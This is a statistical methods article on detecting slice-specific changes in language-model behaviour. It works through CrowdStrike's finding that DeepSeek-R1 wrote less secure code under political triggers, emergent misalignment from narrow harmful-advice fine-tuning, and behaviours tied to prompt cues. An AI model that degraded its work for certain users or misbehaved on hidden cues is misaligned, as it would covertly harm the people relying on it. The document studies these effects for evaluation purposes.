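Even after a perfect adjustment for length, a model's remaining advantage is an average over topics, so it may come from only a few of them. The θ<sub>t</sub> terms in the regression above describe how the advantage differs between topics, but an ordinary style-controlled ranking leaves them out. AlpacaEval's difficulty term captures these differences only to the extent that they correlate with instruction difficulty.

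Scale AI found such a difference when it compared Claude models with and without extended thinking. The thinking versions did better on difficult prompts but about the same on the easier ones, which were much more common. Thinking would therefore seem to matter little in an overall score. Similarly, with style control, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth across all Chatbot Arena prompts in 2024 but tied for first on the hard ones.

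The adjustment can also remove a context-specific effect. Checkpoint B writes longer answers only about elections, so a judge who likes length would prefer B only on that topic, and this preference might vanish when answers of equal length are compared. B's behaviour would still have changed, and the developer would find the change by measuring length in each slice.

LMArena (2025) released a dataset of about 140,000 votes that can be used to test how widely these preferences vary. It includes the length and formatting of each answer, along with labels for categories such as mathematics, coding and creative writing. LMArena found that its style coefficients had been fairly stable over time, but a stable coefficient can still be an average of very different preferences.

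## Deciding which slice-specific effects are real

In a test with many slices, a few will almost always seem to show an unusually large change in the model's behaviour. Chance alone can produce such changes, so a developer needs to know how large a difference to expect from noise before looking for a cause.

### Why interactions need more data

Suppose a developer gives half of *N* prompts to the old model and half to the new one, and divides each half equally between two slices. Let σ be the standard deviation of the answers within a cell. The main effect is the difference between two averages of *N*/2 answers, so its standard error is

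√(σ² / (*N*/2) + σ² / (*N*/2)) = 2σ / √*N*

The interaction, which here means the difference between the two slices' shifts, combines four averages of *N*/4 answers:

√(4 × σ² / (*N*/4)) = 4σ / √*N*

The interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's, and halving a standard error takes four times as much data. An interaction as large as the main effect therefore needs four times the data, and one half as large needs 16 times. Gelman (2018) calculates in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* that if a study has an 80% chance of detecting its main effect, an interaction half that size would reach statistical significance only 10% of the time. When it did, the estimate would be more than three times too large on average, because only an overestimate could pass the threshold.

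The half is Gelman's guess about typical interactions. A follow-up, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), shows how the answer changes with the pattern of effects:

| Shift in slice A | Shift in slice B | Main effect | Interaction | Data needed, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | the same |

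With *k* equal slices, the standard error of an interaction (one slice's shift minus the average shift of the others) is *k* / √(*k* − 1) times that of the main effect, or 4.6 times for 20 slices. But if a model's refusals rise by 40 points in only one of the 20 slices, the main effect is just 2 points, and the developer needs only 1/19 as much data to detect the interaction as to detect the main effect. This applies only if the developer chose that slice in advance.

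Data Colada describes the common mistake of claiming an interaction because one effect is statistically significant and the other is not, without testing the difference between them. Suppose refusals rise by 6 points on medicine and 3 on law, each with a standard error of 2.5. Only the first rise is significant, but the difference between them is 3 points with a standard error of 3.5, which could easily be due to chance.

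### The largest of many differences

Suppose a developer measures the change in refusal rate in 50 slices, each with a standard error of 6 points, and the model has not changed. The largest measured rise will be about 13.5 points on average. When real effects exist, the slice with the largest measured rise will tend to be one where chance added to the effect, so its estimate will usually be too high.

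The relevant number of comparisons includes those an analyst could easily have made but didn't. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) discusses a study that found that 52% of babies born to "very attractive" parents were girls, against 44% for everyone else. The study's five-point attractiveness scale and several waves of data allowed 20 plausible comparisons by the paper's count, so one significant result is unsurprising. Known differences in sex ratios are also typically below 1 percentage point, so a gap of 8 points is hard to believe.

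### DeepSeek's code and political triggers

The US security company CrowdStrike tested code written by DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its report, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), found that the model wrote less secure code when its system prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

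The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and 121 versions of the system prompt. The basic version described the model as an assistant that generates code, and most of the others added a customer, a place or group, or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The model answered every combination of task and prompt five times, giving 30,250 answers. Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. When checked against a person's scores for 85 answers, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

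Without any additions, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this 43% relative increase as almost 50%.

Each version of the prompt received 250 answers. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, and all answers are independent, the standard error of the 8.2-point difference is

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 3.8 points

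The difference is about 2.2 standard errors (a *z*-score of 2.2). Chance would produce a rise at least that large in about 1.4% of comparisons. With 120 independent comparisons, the probability of at least one such rise is 1 − 0.986<sup>120</sup>, or about 80%, even if no addition to the prompt has any effect.

However, all 120 comparisons use the same baseline, so they are not independent. If the baseline rate happened to be low, many prompts would seem to raise it, and if it happened to be high, hardly any would. False alarms therefore tend to come in groups, which lowers the probability of at least one to between a quarter and a third. Even then, the Tibet figure on its own is weak evidence.

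Besides this one figure, CrowdStrike reports that several additions had statistically significant effects, and that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, made the code significantly less secure. It found similar and often stronger biases in a smaller model trained on R1's answers. R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. Even with only 250 requests, the standard error of that rate would be about 3 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the refusals. But a model can often refuse to write code for a group without writing worse code when it complies, so the refusals do not show whether the code is less secure.

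Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out particularly bad results. CrowdStrike gave the rate for one very specific scenario but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. Uren wrote of the general rates, "Your guess is as good as ours".

Figures CrowdStrike released two months earlier support this concern. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* gives a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems with no place or group mentioned. If this comes from the same tests, it is 57 answers out of 250, compared with 68 when the system was in Tibet. Tibet would then account for 4.4 of the 8.2 points (standard error 3.9), and the control system for the other 3.8.

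The same article reports a rate of 42.1% for control systems run by the Islamic State, which is much stronger evidence of an effect. R1 refused 61% of requests that mentioned this group. No whole number of answers out of 250 gives 42.1%, so CrowdStrike presumably left out the refusals. With about 100 answers remaining, the rise from 22.8% would be about 3.4 standard errors. But the tasks R1 agreed to do may have been ones where it often makes security mistakes, in which case task selection would explain part of the rise.

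### An analysis that could decide it

CrowdStrike could learn much more from the answers it already has by pooling each trigger over all contexts. Its list of additions contains 13 named organisations and what appears to be every combination of 12 contexts and nine options for the place or group, counting "none" in both cases, which makes 121 versions. Each trigger, such as "based in Tibet", and the option with no trigger would then have 3,000 answers across the 12 contexts. The standard error of the difference between a trigger and no trigger would fall to about 1 point, and there would be eight main comparisons instead of 120.

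The analysis should also pair the answers by task, subtracting the rate of vulnerable code without the trigger from the rate with it for each of the 50 tasks, then averaging the differences. This removes variation in task difficulty from the comparison. The spread of the 50 differences also gives a standard error that applies to new tasks of the same kind. If the trigger's true effect varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error would be about 1.7 points instead of 1.

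A prompt that mentions an ordinary place is a better baseline than a bare prompt, because any information about the user might change the code. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave two other models programming problems along with one of 18 descriptions of the developer's nationality, gender and experience. Compared with a neutral prompt, the descriptions lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's correctness by an average of 1.54 percentage points. All 18 raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, by 3.4–5.7%. Gupta and colleagues found no systematic link between particular descriptions and security flaws. They didn't test DeepSeek or political triggers, but their results suggest comparing Tibet with an ordinary place as well as with no place. CrowdStrike's list includes "based in the USA", though several politically neutral countries would be better than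 one.

Refusals should be counted separately, and the security comparison should use only tasks that the model answered both with and without the trigger. The judge's input should omit the trigger, since the judge might score code more harshly if the input says it is for the Islamic State. Finally, someone should repeat the test on new tasks. CrowdStrike tried a more complex request, for a Uyghur community website, and found severe flaws every time. A football fan club's website had milder flaws. But the researchers wrote the Uyghur prompt to include several triggers they had already identified, and they give no rates for the fan club.

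### A failed replication

Two researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tried and failed to reproduce the effect. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by the LessWrong user gersonkroiz, describes four tests. In the first, R1 answered 20 tasks five times each with two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers and with a control, and a language model scored the security of the code. The second replaced the scores with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws. The third measured whether the triggers made R1 worse at programming in general, and the fourth checked 282 samples from a security benchmark with an automatic code analyser. The researchers noticed no difference in any of the tests.

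The first test could easily have missed a real effect. It had 100 answers per condition, and about 85% of the baseline code was already vulnerable. If a trigger changed the log-odds as much as in CrowdStrike's Tibet example, the rate would rise only from 85% to 90%, and a test of this size would detect that about one time in five. The fourth test was better, with roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting an 8-point rise if each condition had 282 answers and the baseline rate was near 19%.

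gersonkroiz points out that CrowdStrike's post leaves out many details of the experiment and that neither replicator had a background in security. The failed attempt should lower one's confidence in a large effect that appears in all kinds of code, but it says little about a rise of a few points on CrowdStrike's own tasks.

### Corrections for many tests

The Bonferroni correction, the oldest remedy for multiple comparisons, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 120 tests and an overall threshold of 5%, each *p*-value has to be below 0.0004. A difference then needs to be about 3.5 standard errors, or 13 points in CrowdStrike's comparison of single prompts. With the eight pooled triggers, the threshold would be 2.7 standard errors, or about 3 points if the standard error is 1 point. Running fewer tests on the same data helps more here than any choice of correction.

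Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm, so it misses many real effects. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false alarms among the findings. One ranks the *p*-values of *m* tests from smallest to largest and looks for the largest rank *i* at which

*p*<sub>i</sub> ≤ *i* × *q* / *m*

where *q* is the share of false alarms one will accept. All results up to that rank count as findings. The Tibet result has a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.03. With *q* at 10%, it would count only if about 35 of the 120 prompts had *p*-values at least as small. A single borderline result fails, but the same result could pass as one of many.

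Gelman and colleagues compare the corrections using data from a programme for premature babies at eight sites. Without a correction, the programme had a statistically significant effect at seven sites. Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% left six significant, and Bonferroni left five.

### Searching on one half, testing on the other

Corrections require a list of all the tests, which often doesn't exist when a developer has browsed through the results or used an algorithm to find slices. To avoid this problem, the developer can search one half of the data freely, write down the few most interesting slices, and test only those on the other half. Any correction then needs to cover only these few tests. The second half matters because differences found by searching often shrink in new data, as they did for Repantis and colleagues.

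The split should be by task, with all the answers to a task in the same half. If three of the answers are in one half and two in the other, and the task happens to suit the slice, it will affect both halves, and the second half will seem to confirm a quirk of that task.

The disadvantage is lower power. With 25 of CrowdStrike's 50 tasks in each half, each prompt would have 125 answers for the final test. Under the earlier assumptions, a true 8.2-point rise would then be significant only about a third of the time. New data are better if the developer can afford them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, the developer needs about 410 answers with the trigger and 410 without, from as many new tasks as possible. Those 820 or so answers are less than 3% of the number CrowdStrike collected.

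### Pooling in place of corrections

Gelman and colleagues argue that a mixed-effects regression usually makes corrections unnecessary. A correction keeps each estimate where it is and widens its interval, whereas partial pooling moves the estimates towards each other. If two slices have the same standard error, pooling multiplies the *z*-score of the difference between them by

1 / √(1 + squared standard error / between-slice variance)

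| Standard deviation between slices | Factor | Raw *z*-score needed for a pooled *z*-score of 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the standard error | 0.45 | 4.4 |
| Equal to the standard error | 0.71 | 2.8 |
| Three times the standard error | 0.95 | 2.1 |

With partial pooling, the evidence needed to call a slice-specific effect real depends on how much the slices really differ, not on how many there are. When they differ a lot, pooling changes the estimates little, whereas a Bonferroni correction still becomes stricter with each added slice.

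A simulation by Gelman and colleagues shows the benefit when true differences are small. They based it on a study of coaching for a US college admission test in eight schools, where the standard errors ranged from 9 to 18 points. They drew the true effects from a distribution with a standard deviation of 5, and compared every pair of schools in 1,000 simulated studies:

| | Separate estimates | Partial pooling |
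|---|---|---|
| Studies with at least one significant difference | 47% | 5% |
| Share of all comparisons that were significant | 7% | 0.5% |
| Significant comparisons with the right sign | 63% | 89% |

Pooling made the claims more reliable mainly because it greatly reduced their number. In other data, pooling can lead to more claims than a false discovery correction does. When Gelman and colleagues compared average mathematics scores between US states, where the true differences are large, they could confidently rank more pairs of states with pooling than with the correction.

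The argument has two conditions. First, the effects should be unlikely to be exactly zero. Gelman and colleagues think this is true of most social science but accept that in genetics, where most genes may have no effect at all, false discovery rates can make more sense. Second, the groups should be exchangeable, meaning that nobody has a reason beforehand to expect a larger effect in one than in another. They warn against treating 120 combinations of outcome, treatment, sex and race as 120 interchangeable groups. The same applies to CrowdStrike's 120 altered prompts, which share triggers and contexts. A regression for the crossed prompts should include this structure:

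`glmer(vulnerable ~ 1 + (1 | trigger) + (1 | context) + (1 | trigger:context) + (1 | task) + (1 | task:trigger), family = binomial)`

It would pull the estimate for Tibetan control systems towards the estimates for Tibet and for control systems, which is more sensible than pulling it towards the average of all prompts.

### When pooling hides a real outlier

Partial pooling works badly for the kind of effect that safety researchers worry about most. Suppose that after a round of training, a model's rate of harmful answers rises by 40 points in one slice out of 50 and doesn't change in the others. The average shift is 0.8 points and the variance between slices is about 31. If each slice has a standard error of 6 points and the affected slice happens to measure exactly 40, its pooled estimate is

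0.8 + 31 / (31 + 36) × (40 − 0.8) ≈ 19 points

The 95% interval, from about 11 to 27, does not contain the true value. A developer would still notice this slice, but would underestimate the problem by half. With a standard error of 12 points, the pooled estimate would be about 8, and its interval would include zero.

The regression attributes most of the large shift to noise because it assumes that shifts follow a normal distribution, and the 49 unaffected slices make its estimate of the typical shift small. Under the fitted distribution, a slice should measure 39 points above the average less than once in 100,000 times. A result that improbable means the distribution is probably wrong.

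A heavy-tailed prior, which allows for rare but very large effects, reduces this problem. Student's *t* distribution with few degrees of freedom is a common choice. Another is a mixture, for example one that gives each slice a 98% chance of no shift and a 2% chance of a shift drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30 points:

| Measured shift | Pooled, normal prior | Pooled, mixture prior |
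|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5 points | 0.1 points |
| 20 points | 10 points | 9 points |
| 40 points | 19 points | 38 points |

The mixture treats the 10-point shift as noise and leaves the 40-point shift almost unchanged. Using a heavy tail therefore doesn't mean accepting every surprising result. Gelman and a colleague used a heavy-tailed prior to reanalyse the data on attractive parents. They found only a 58% probability that such parents have more daughters, and they estimated the difference at well under 1 percentage point.

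Heavy-tailed priors are hard to set because the data contain little information about rare events. With one outlier in 50 slices, the 2% and the 30 points are mostly guesses, and the estimate for a shift of 20 points depends heavily on them, so the developer should try several priors. The developer would also need Bayesian software, because lme4 assumes normal random effects.

Whichever prior the developer chooses, a report should give the raw estimate, the pooled estimate and the number of slices examined. From "raw +40, pooled +19, one of 50 slices", a reader can see that the slice is unusual and that its raw effect is well above what the regression predicted. Given only the pooled figure, the reader would see a moderate problem. A large gap between the two estimates is a good reason to retest the slice with new prompts. Because the new prompts weren't used to choose the slice, their raw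 average has no upward bias from selection.

### Choosing a threshold

How much evidence to require depends on what a mistake would cost. It is worth investigating a slice if

probability that the effect is real × cost of missing it > probability that it is not real × cost of a false alarm

If a false alarm wastes one day of work and a missed effect does as much damage as losing 99 days, the developer should investigate any effect with more than a 1% chance of being real. For a slice where answers may have become slightly longer, a missed effect might do only as much damage as a false alarm, so the threshold would be 50%.

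Retesting only the slices with large measured rises can keep both misses and false alarms rare. Suppose again that there are 50 slices with standard errors of 6 points, but that the one real shift is 20 points. With a one-sided Bonferroni threshold of 18.5 points, the developer would detect it 60% of the time. The developer could instead retest every slice with a measured rise above 10 points, using new prompts, four times as many as in the first test, and act only if the rise in the retest is also above 10. On average this means retesting about three slices, which adds roughly a quarter to the total number of prompts. The chance of detecting the real shift rises to 95%, and the chance of acting on a false one falls from 5% to about 0.1%. Dividing the same number of extra prompts equally among all 50 slices, and keeping the Bonferroni correction, would raise detection only to about 74%.

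Weak evidence of a slice-specific effect can justify a retest, especially when the behaviour is dangerous, but retraining a model or publicly accusing its developer should require much stronger evidence. A company that wanted to use DeepSeek-R1 for a Tibetan client would have had good reason to run its own test after reading CrowdStrike's post, even though the 27.2% figure alone was not enough to show that mentioning Tibet made the code worse.

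## Tracing broad and narrow changes through training

Comparing a finished model with its predecessor can show that a behaviour changed in some slices and not in others. To find out when the change began and whether it started in one slice and spread, a developer needs to measure the behaviour during training. Finding out what caused the change also requires comparing the run with one that lacks the suspected cause.

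### Following a run and its control

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the slices and prompts before training, and keep them and the sampling settings fixed.
2. Score the starting model and several checkpoints on every prompt.
3. Subtract the starting model's score in each slice from all the later scores.
4. Do the same for a control run, which starts from the same model and differs only in the ingredient under study.
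5. Repeat both runs with several random seeds, then compare the changes slice by slice.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, studied why models often become less safe after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), even on harmless data. They trained two small open-weight models on two sets of ordinary questions and answers. After each of five passes through the data, they saved a checkpoint and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests it fulfilled. The fine-tuned models always fulfilled substantially more than the starting model. But in the most extreme case, the share fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% among models that differed only in their random seed.

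A seed affects all of a model's answers, so adding prompts does not average its effect away. Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 4 points. The difference between one trained run and one control run has a standard error of at least 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points, however many prompts the developer uses. With five seeds of each, the standard error can fall to about 2.5 points. A developer needs several seeds to find out what a kind of training does in general, but not to describe one finished model.

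As a control, Fraser and colleagues had one of the models answer the training questions, then trained it on its own answers. The questions and training method were the same, but the answers contained nothing new to the model. The model became only slightly less safe. Most of the damage therefore came from the content or format of the new answers, not from fine-tuning itself.

Control data should differ from the other data only in the property under study. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions became common in the first phase, dropped sharply after only 40 examples of safe advice, and stayed rare when the risky advice returned. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the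 rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They tested only one model on eight questions, but a developer can easily check for the same mismatch.

### Difference-in-differences

Economists use the term difference-in-differences for subtracting the change in a control group from the change in a treated group. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used the method to measure how well language models memorise their training data. A model predicts a passage better after training on it, but it also gets better at predicting text in general. To separate the two, they compared passages from one training batch with passages the model never trained on:

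memorisation = (later score − earlier score, trained passages) − (later score − earlier score, untrained passages)

The score is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a passage. The earlier score comes from the checkpoint just before the model trained on the batch. In Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in the larger models.

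The method relies on two assumptions. "Parallel trends" means that without the training, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average. "No anticipation" means that training on a batch has no effect before it happens. Checkpoints from before the batch can provide a partial test of parallel trends, because the two groups should already have been changing by similar amounts on average.

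Lesci and colleagues took their control group from the same run. With behaviour, this can remove part of the effect. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on long election articles, and trains a control run on the same number of ordinary articles:

| Average length in words | Start | Control run | Election run | Difference between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 200 | 220 | 250 | +30 |
| Elections | 300 | 320 | 420 | +100 |

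If cooking in the election run serves as the control, the estimate for elections is (420 − 300) − (250 − 200) = 70 words. If elections in the control run serve instead, the estimate is (420 − 300) − (320 − 300) = 100 words. The 70 words are only the context-specific part, because the election articles also added 30 words to the cooking answers. A slice is a safe control only if the training cannot affect it, and a developer looking for a broad shift doesn't know whether it can.

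Whether the parallel trends assumption holds can also depend on the scale. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains that if it holds in raw units, it generally fails in logarithms, and vice versa. Suppose refusals rise from 20% to 30% in a slice that the training targeted, and from 2% to 4% in another slice. The targeted slice rose by 8 percentage points more. But its refusals grew by a factor of 1.5 while the other slice's doubled, so in logarithms the training seems to have held refusals down.

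According to *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020), the scale doesn't matter when a similar condition holds for the whole distribution of results, not just their average. Random assignment is the best-known way to achieve this. Training runs that start from the same model and differ in only one ingredient come close to random assignment, which is another reason to prefer a control run to a control slice.

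### Slices that drift back by themselves

Developers often watch the slices where the starting model did worst. These slices tend to improve even if the training has no effect, because of regression to the mean. Chance probably lowered their first scores, and is unlikely to lower the next ones as much. For the same reason, as *Implementation Science Workshop* points out, the heaviest users of health care in one year tend to need less the next, with or without a programme to help them.

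The size of the drift is easy to estimate:

expected second score = average + *w* × (first score − average)

*w* is the same weight as in partial pooling. Suppose refusal rates average 10% across slices, the true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the standard error is also 3 points. Then *w* is 9 / (9 + 9) = 0.5, and a slice first measured at 19% will average 14.5% when measured again. The standard error should include only the noise that changes between the two measurements. If the prompts stay fixed, that noise is the randomness in the answers, so sampling more answers to each prompt reduces the drift.

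*Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends measuring the drift in a control group or in a period without intervention. A developer can measure it without intervention by scoring the starting model twice. A control run also works, since its scores drift back from the same starting values.

Choosing control slices for their similar starting scores sometimes reduces bias but can also create it, according to *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies*. Suppose the model refuses about 20% of medical prompts and 10% of travel prompts. To match the medical score, the developer picks travel slices that happened to measure 20%. At the next checkpoint, those slices measure 15%, while the medical slices still measure 20%. The difference-in-differences estimate is then a 5-point rise in medical refusals due to training, although the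 model's underlying refusal rates haven't changed.

### Where OpenAI's goblins came from

A developer can follow this procedure only for a behaviour that someone has thought to measure. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that nobody had anticipated. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem especially alarming.

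With GPT-5.4 there was an even bigger rise. This time OpenAI found that the creatures were especially common among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt asking for a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Compared with other traffic, its rate of mentions was higher by a factor of

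(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

The playful prompt could explain part of this gap, but not why mentions kept increasing from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. It used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

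OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. So the company tracked these mentions during training with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's other answers.

Whether this effect was broad or concentrated depends on the scale used to measure it. In the following table, the ratio of 78 and the shares of traffic come from OpenAI's figures, but the rates and the assumption that training tripled both of them are invented.

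| | Mentions per 10,000 responses, before | After | Change | Change in log rate | Extra mentions per million ChatGPT responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 26 | 78 | +52 | +1.10 | +130 |
| All other traffic | 0.33 | 1 | +0.67 | +1.10 | +65 |

On a log scale, training had the same effect with and without the Nerdy prompt, so this is one broad shift with no interaction. In absolute terms, the rate of goblin mentions rose 78 times as much with the prompt as without it, and the one response in 40 that had the prompt produced two thirds of the extra mentions.

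The counts also imply that OpenAI could remove about two thirds of the goblin mentions without changing the model. If everyone who used Nerdy had switched to a personality with the ordinary rate, mentions would have fallen from about 293 to 100 per million responses. Kitagawa's method would attribute this fall entirely to the mix of traffic. OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped as a result.

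But the habit remained in the model. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet mentions rose again compared with GPT-5.4. OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause, and describes a feedback loop that could have made the habit stronger. Training rewards playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model produces more answers that do. Some of these answers then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

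OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, where employees had immediately noticed the goblins, it added an instruction to the prompt as a stopgap.

The evidence for transfer is good but not conclusive, because mentions would also have risen by the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt if some other part of the training had favoured goblins everywhere. A control run without the Nerdy reward could settle this. Answers without the Nerdy prompt could not serve as the control because, if the habit transferred completely, they changed as much on a log scale as answers with it, and difference-in-differences would estimate the reward's effect as zero.

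### Why narrow training spreads

Harmful behaviour can spread beyond its training context in the same way. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance and sport on 168 prompts from other domains. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) investigates why such models do not just learn to give bad advice on one subject. In early experiments, the researchers trained a model on about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not limit the effect to medicine. With a little good advice, the model still became generally misaligned, and with enough to prevent that, it hardly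 learned to give bad medical advice.

The researchers then added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour in other domains:

training loss = loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence on other domains

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's word probabilities have moved from the original model's, and λ is the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. So a narrow solution exists, but ordinary training does not produce it.

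To see why, the researchers compared the narrow solution with the general one. They measured efficiency by scaling the learned change up and down and calculating the loss on the medical training data at each size. The general solution achieved a lower loss with a smaller change to the model. They measured stability by adding noise to the learned change *x*:

*x*′ = √(1 − ε²) *x* + ε*y*

Here *y* is noise at right angles to *x*, and ε is the amount of noise. As ε increased, the loss of the narrow solution rose faster than that of the general solution. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model reverted to the general solution.

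It is less clear why the general solution should fit medical data better. One conjecture is that the narrow model sometimes fails to recognise a question as medical, and then has a very high loss. The loss on a training answer is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that answer. Suppose, as a toy example, that a general model gives every bad answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. A narrow model gives 55% in the 95% of cases when it recognises the question as medical, but only 0.1% in the other 5%, so its average loss is higher, at 0.91. However, language models identify medical questions very reliably, so such lapses may be too rare to matter.

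Even the general solution does not affect all prompts equally. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 prompts was from the training data. After training, prompts closer to the data received more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer of each model that gave the best correlation. For the advice datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which may leave more room for a harmful answer.

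Misalignment was also much weaker when the same training content took the form of code instead of advice, and changing the format reduced it by an average of 52.5%. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models trained on different datasets converge on the same internal direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues found closely related directions for medical and financial advice, with an average similarity of 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. There may therefore be more than one general solution, depending on the data.

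Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also describe the misalignment as broad yet uneven. Using only a model's internal activity on each prompt before the narrow training, they could predict 20–50% of the variance in alignment scores afterwards. A developer could therefore sort test prompts by their distance from the new data before training starts. If the measured shift shrinks with distance, a test made up of distant prompts will underestimate it, and the average shift will depend heavily on the choice of prompts.

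### Behaviour tied to a cue

Training can also tie a behaviour to an unrelated cue. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built an extreme example by teaching a small model to answer multiple-choice questions as either Alice or Bob. Alice answers correctly if the prompt begins with "Distribution: A" and refuses if it begins with "Distribution: B", while Bob does the opposite. At first the model chose each name about half the time.

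The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, but only on questions labelled A. Across five seeds, average accuracy on these questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on identical questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The model still knew the answers, but it had learned to respond as Alice every time, and Alice refuses questions labelled B.

If a developer used the B questions as a control, difference-in-differences would give (63 − 40) − (0 − 40) = 63 points, although accuracy on the A questions rose by only 23. The control slice therefore exaggerates the effect here, whereas in the goblin case it hides it. Barzdukas and colleagues do not expect natural failures to resemble their example closely, but frontier models can often tell kinds of tasks apart, and the differences between them could act as cues.

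### Inoculation prompting and its controls

Inoculation prompting, which two groups of researchers introduced in 2025, deliberately adds a cue to training prompts. Suppose a developer wants a model to answer in French without being playful, but the only available training answers are both French and playful. The developer adds "Give a playful response" to every training prompt and leaves it out when people use the model. Since the prompt already asks for playfulness, training puts less pressure on the model to become playful by default. Ideally, the model still learns to answer in French.

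However, the added sentence is also a fixed pattern, and the model may learn to do everything in the training data only when that pattern is present. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* calls this conditionalization. Without the sentence, the model might then stop being playful, but also stop answering in French. Dubiński and colleagues' conditional misalignment is a harmful version of the same effect.

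To separate the meaning of the added prompt from the effect of having any fixed cue, the post compares several kinds of training prompt across seven experimental setups:

| Prompt during training | Asks for the unwanted trait | Adds a fixed cue |
|---|---|---|
| Same neutral prompt as in the test | no | no |
| Irrelevant sentence | no | yes |
| Inoculation prompt | yes | yes |
| Inoculation prompt in many wordings | yes | much less |

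The irrelevant sentences included the fact that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise. In five of the seven setups, these sentences suppressed some traits moderately or strongly, occasionally as much as real inoculation prompts did. In one setup, which taught the model to answer in Spanish and in capital letters, they made the traits generalize better. Results in the remaining setup were inconclusive.

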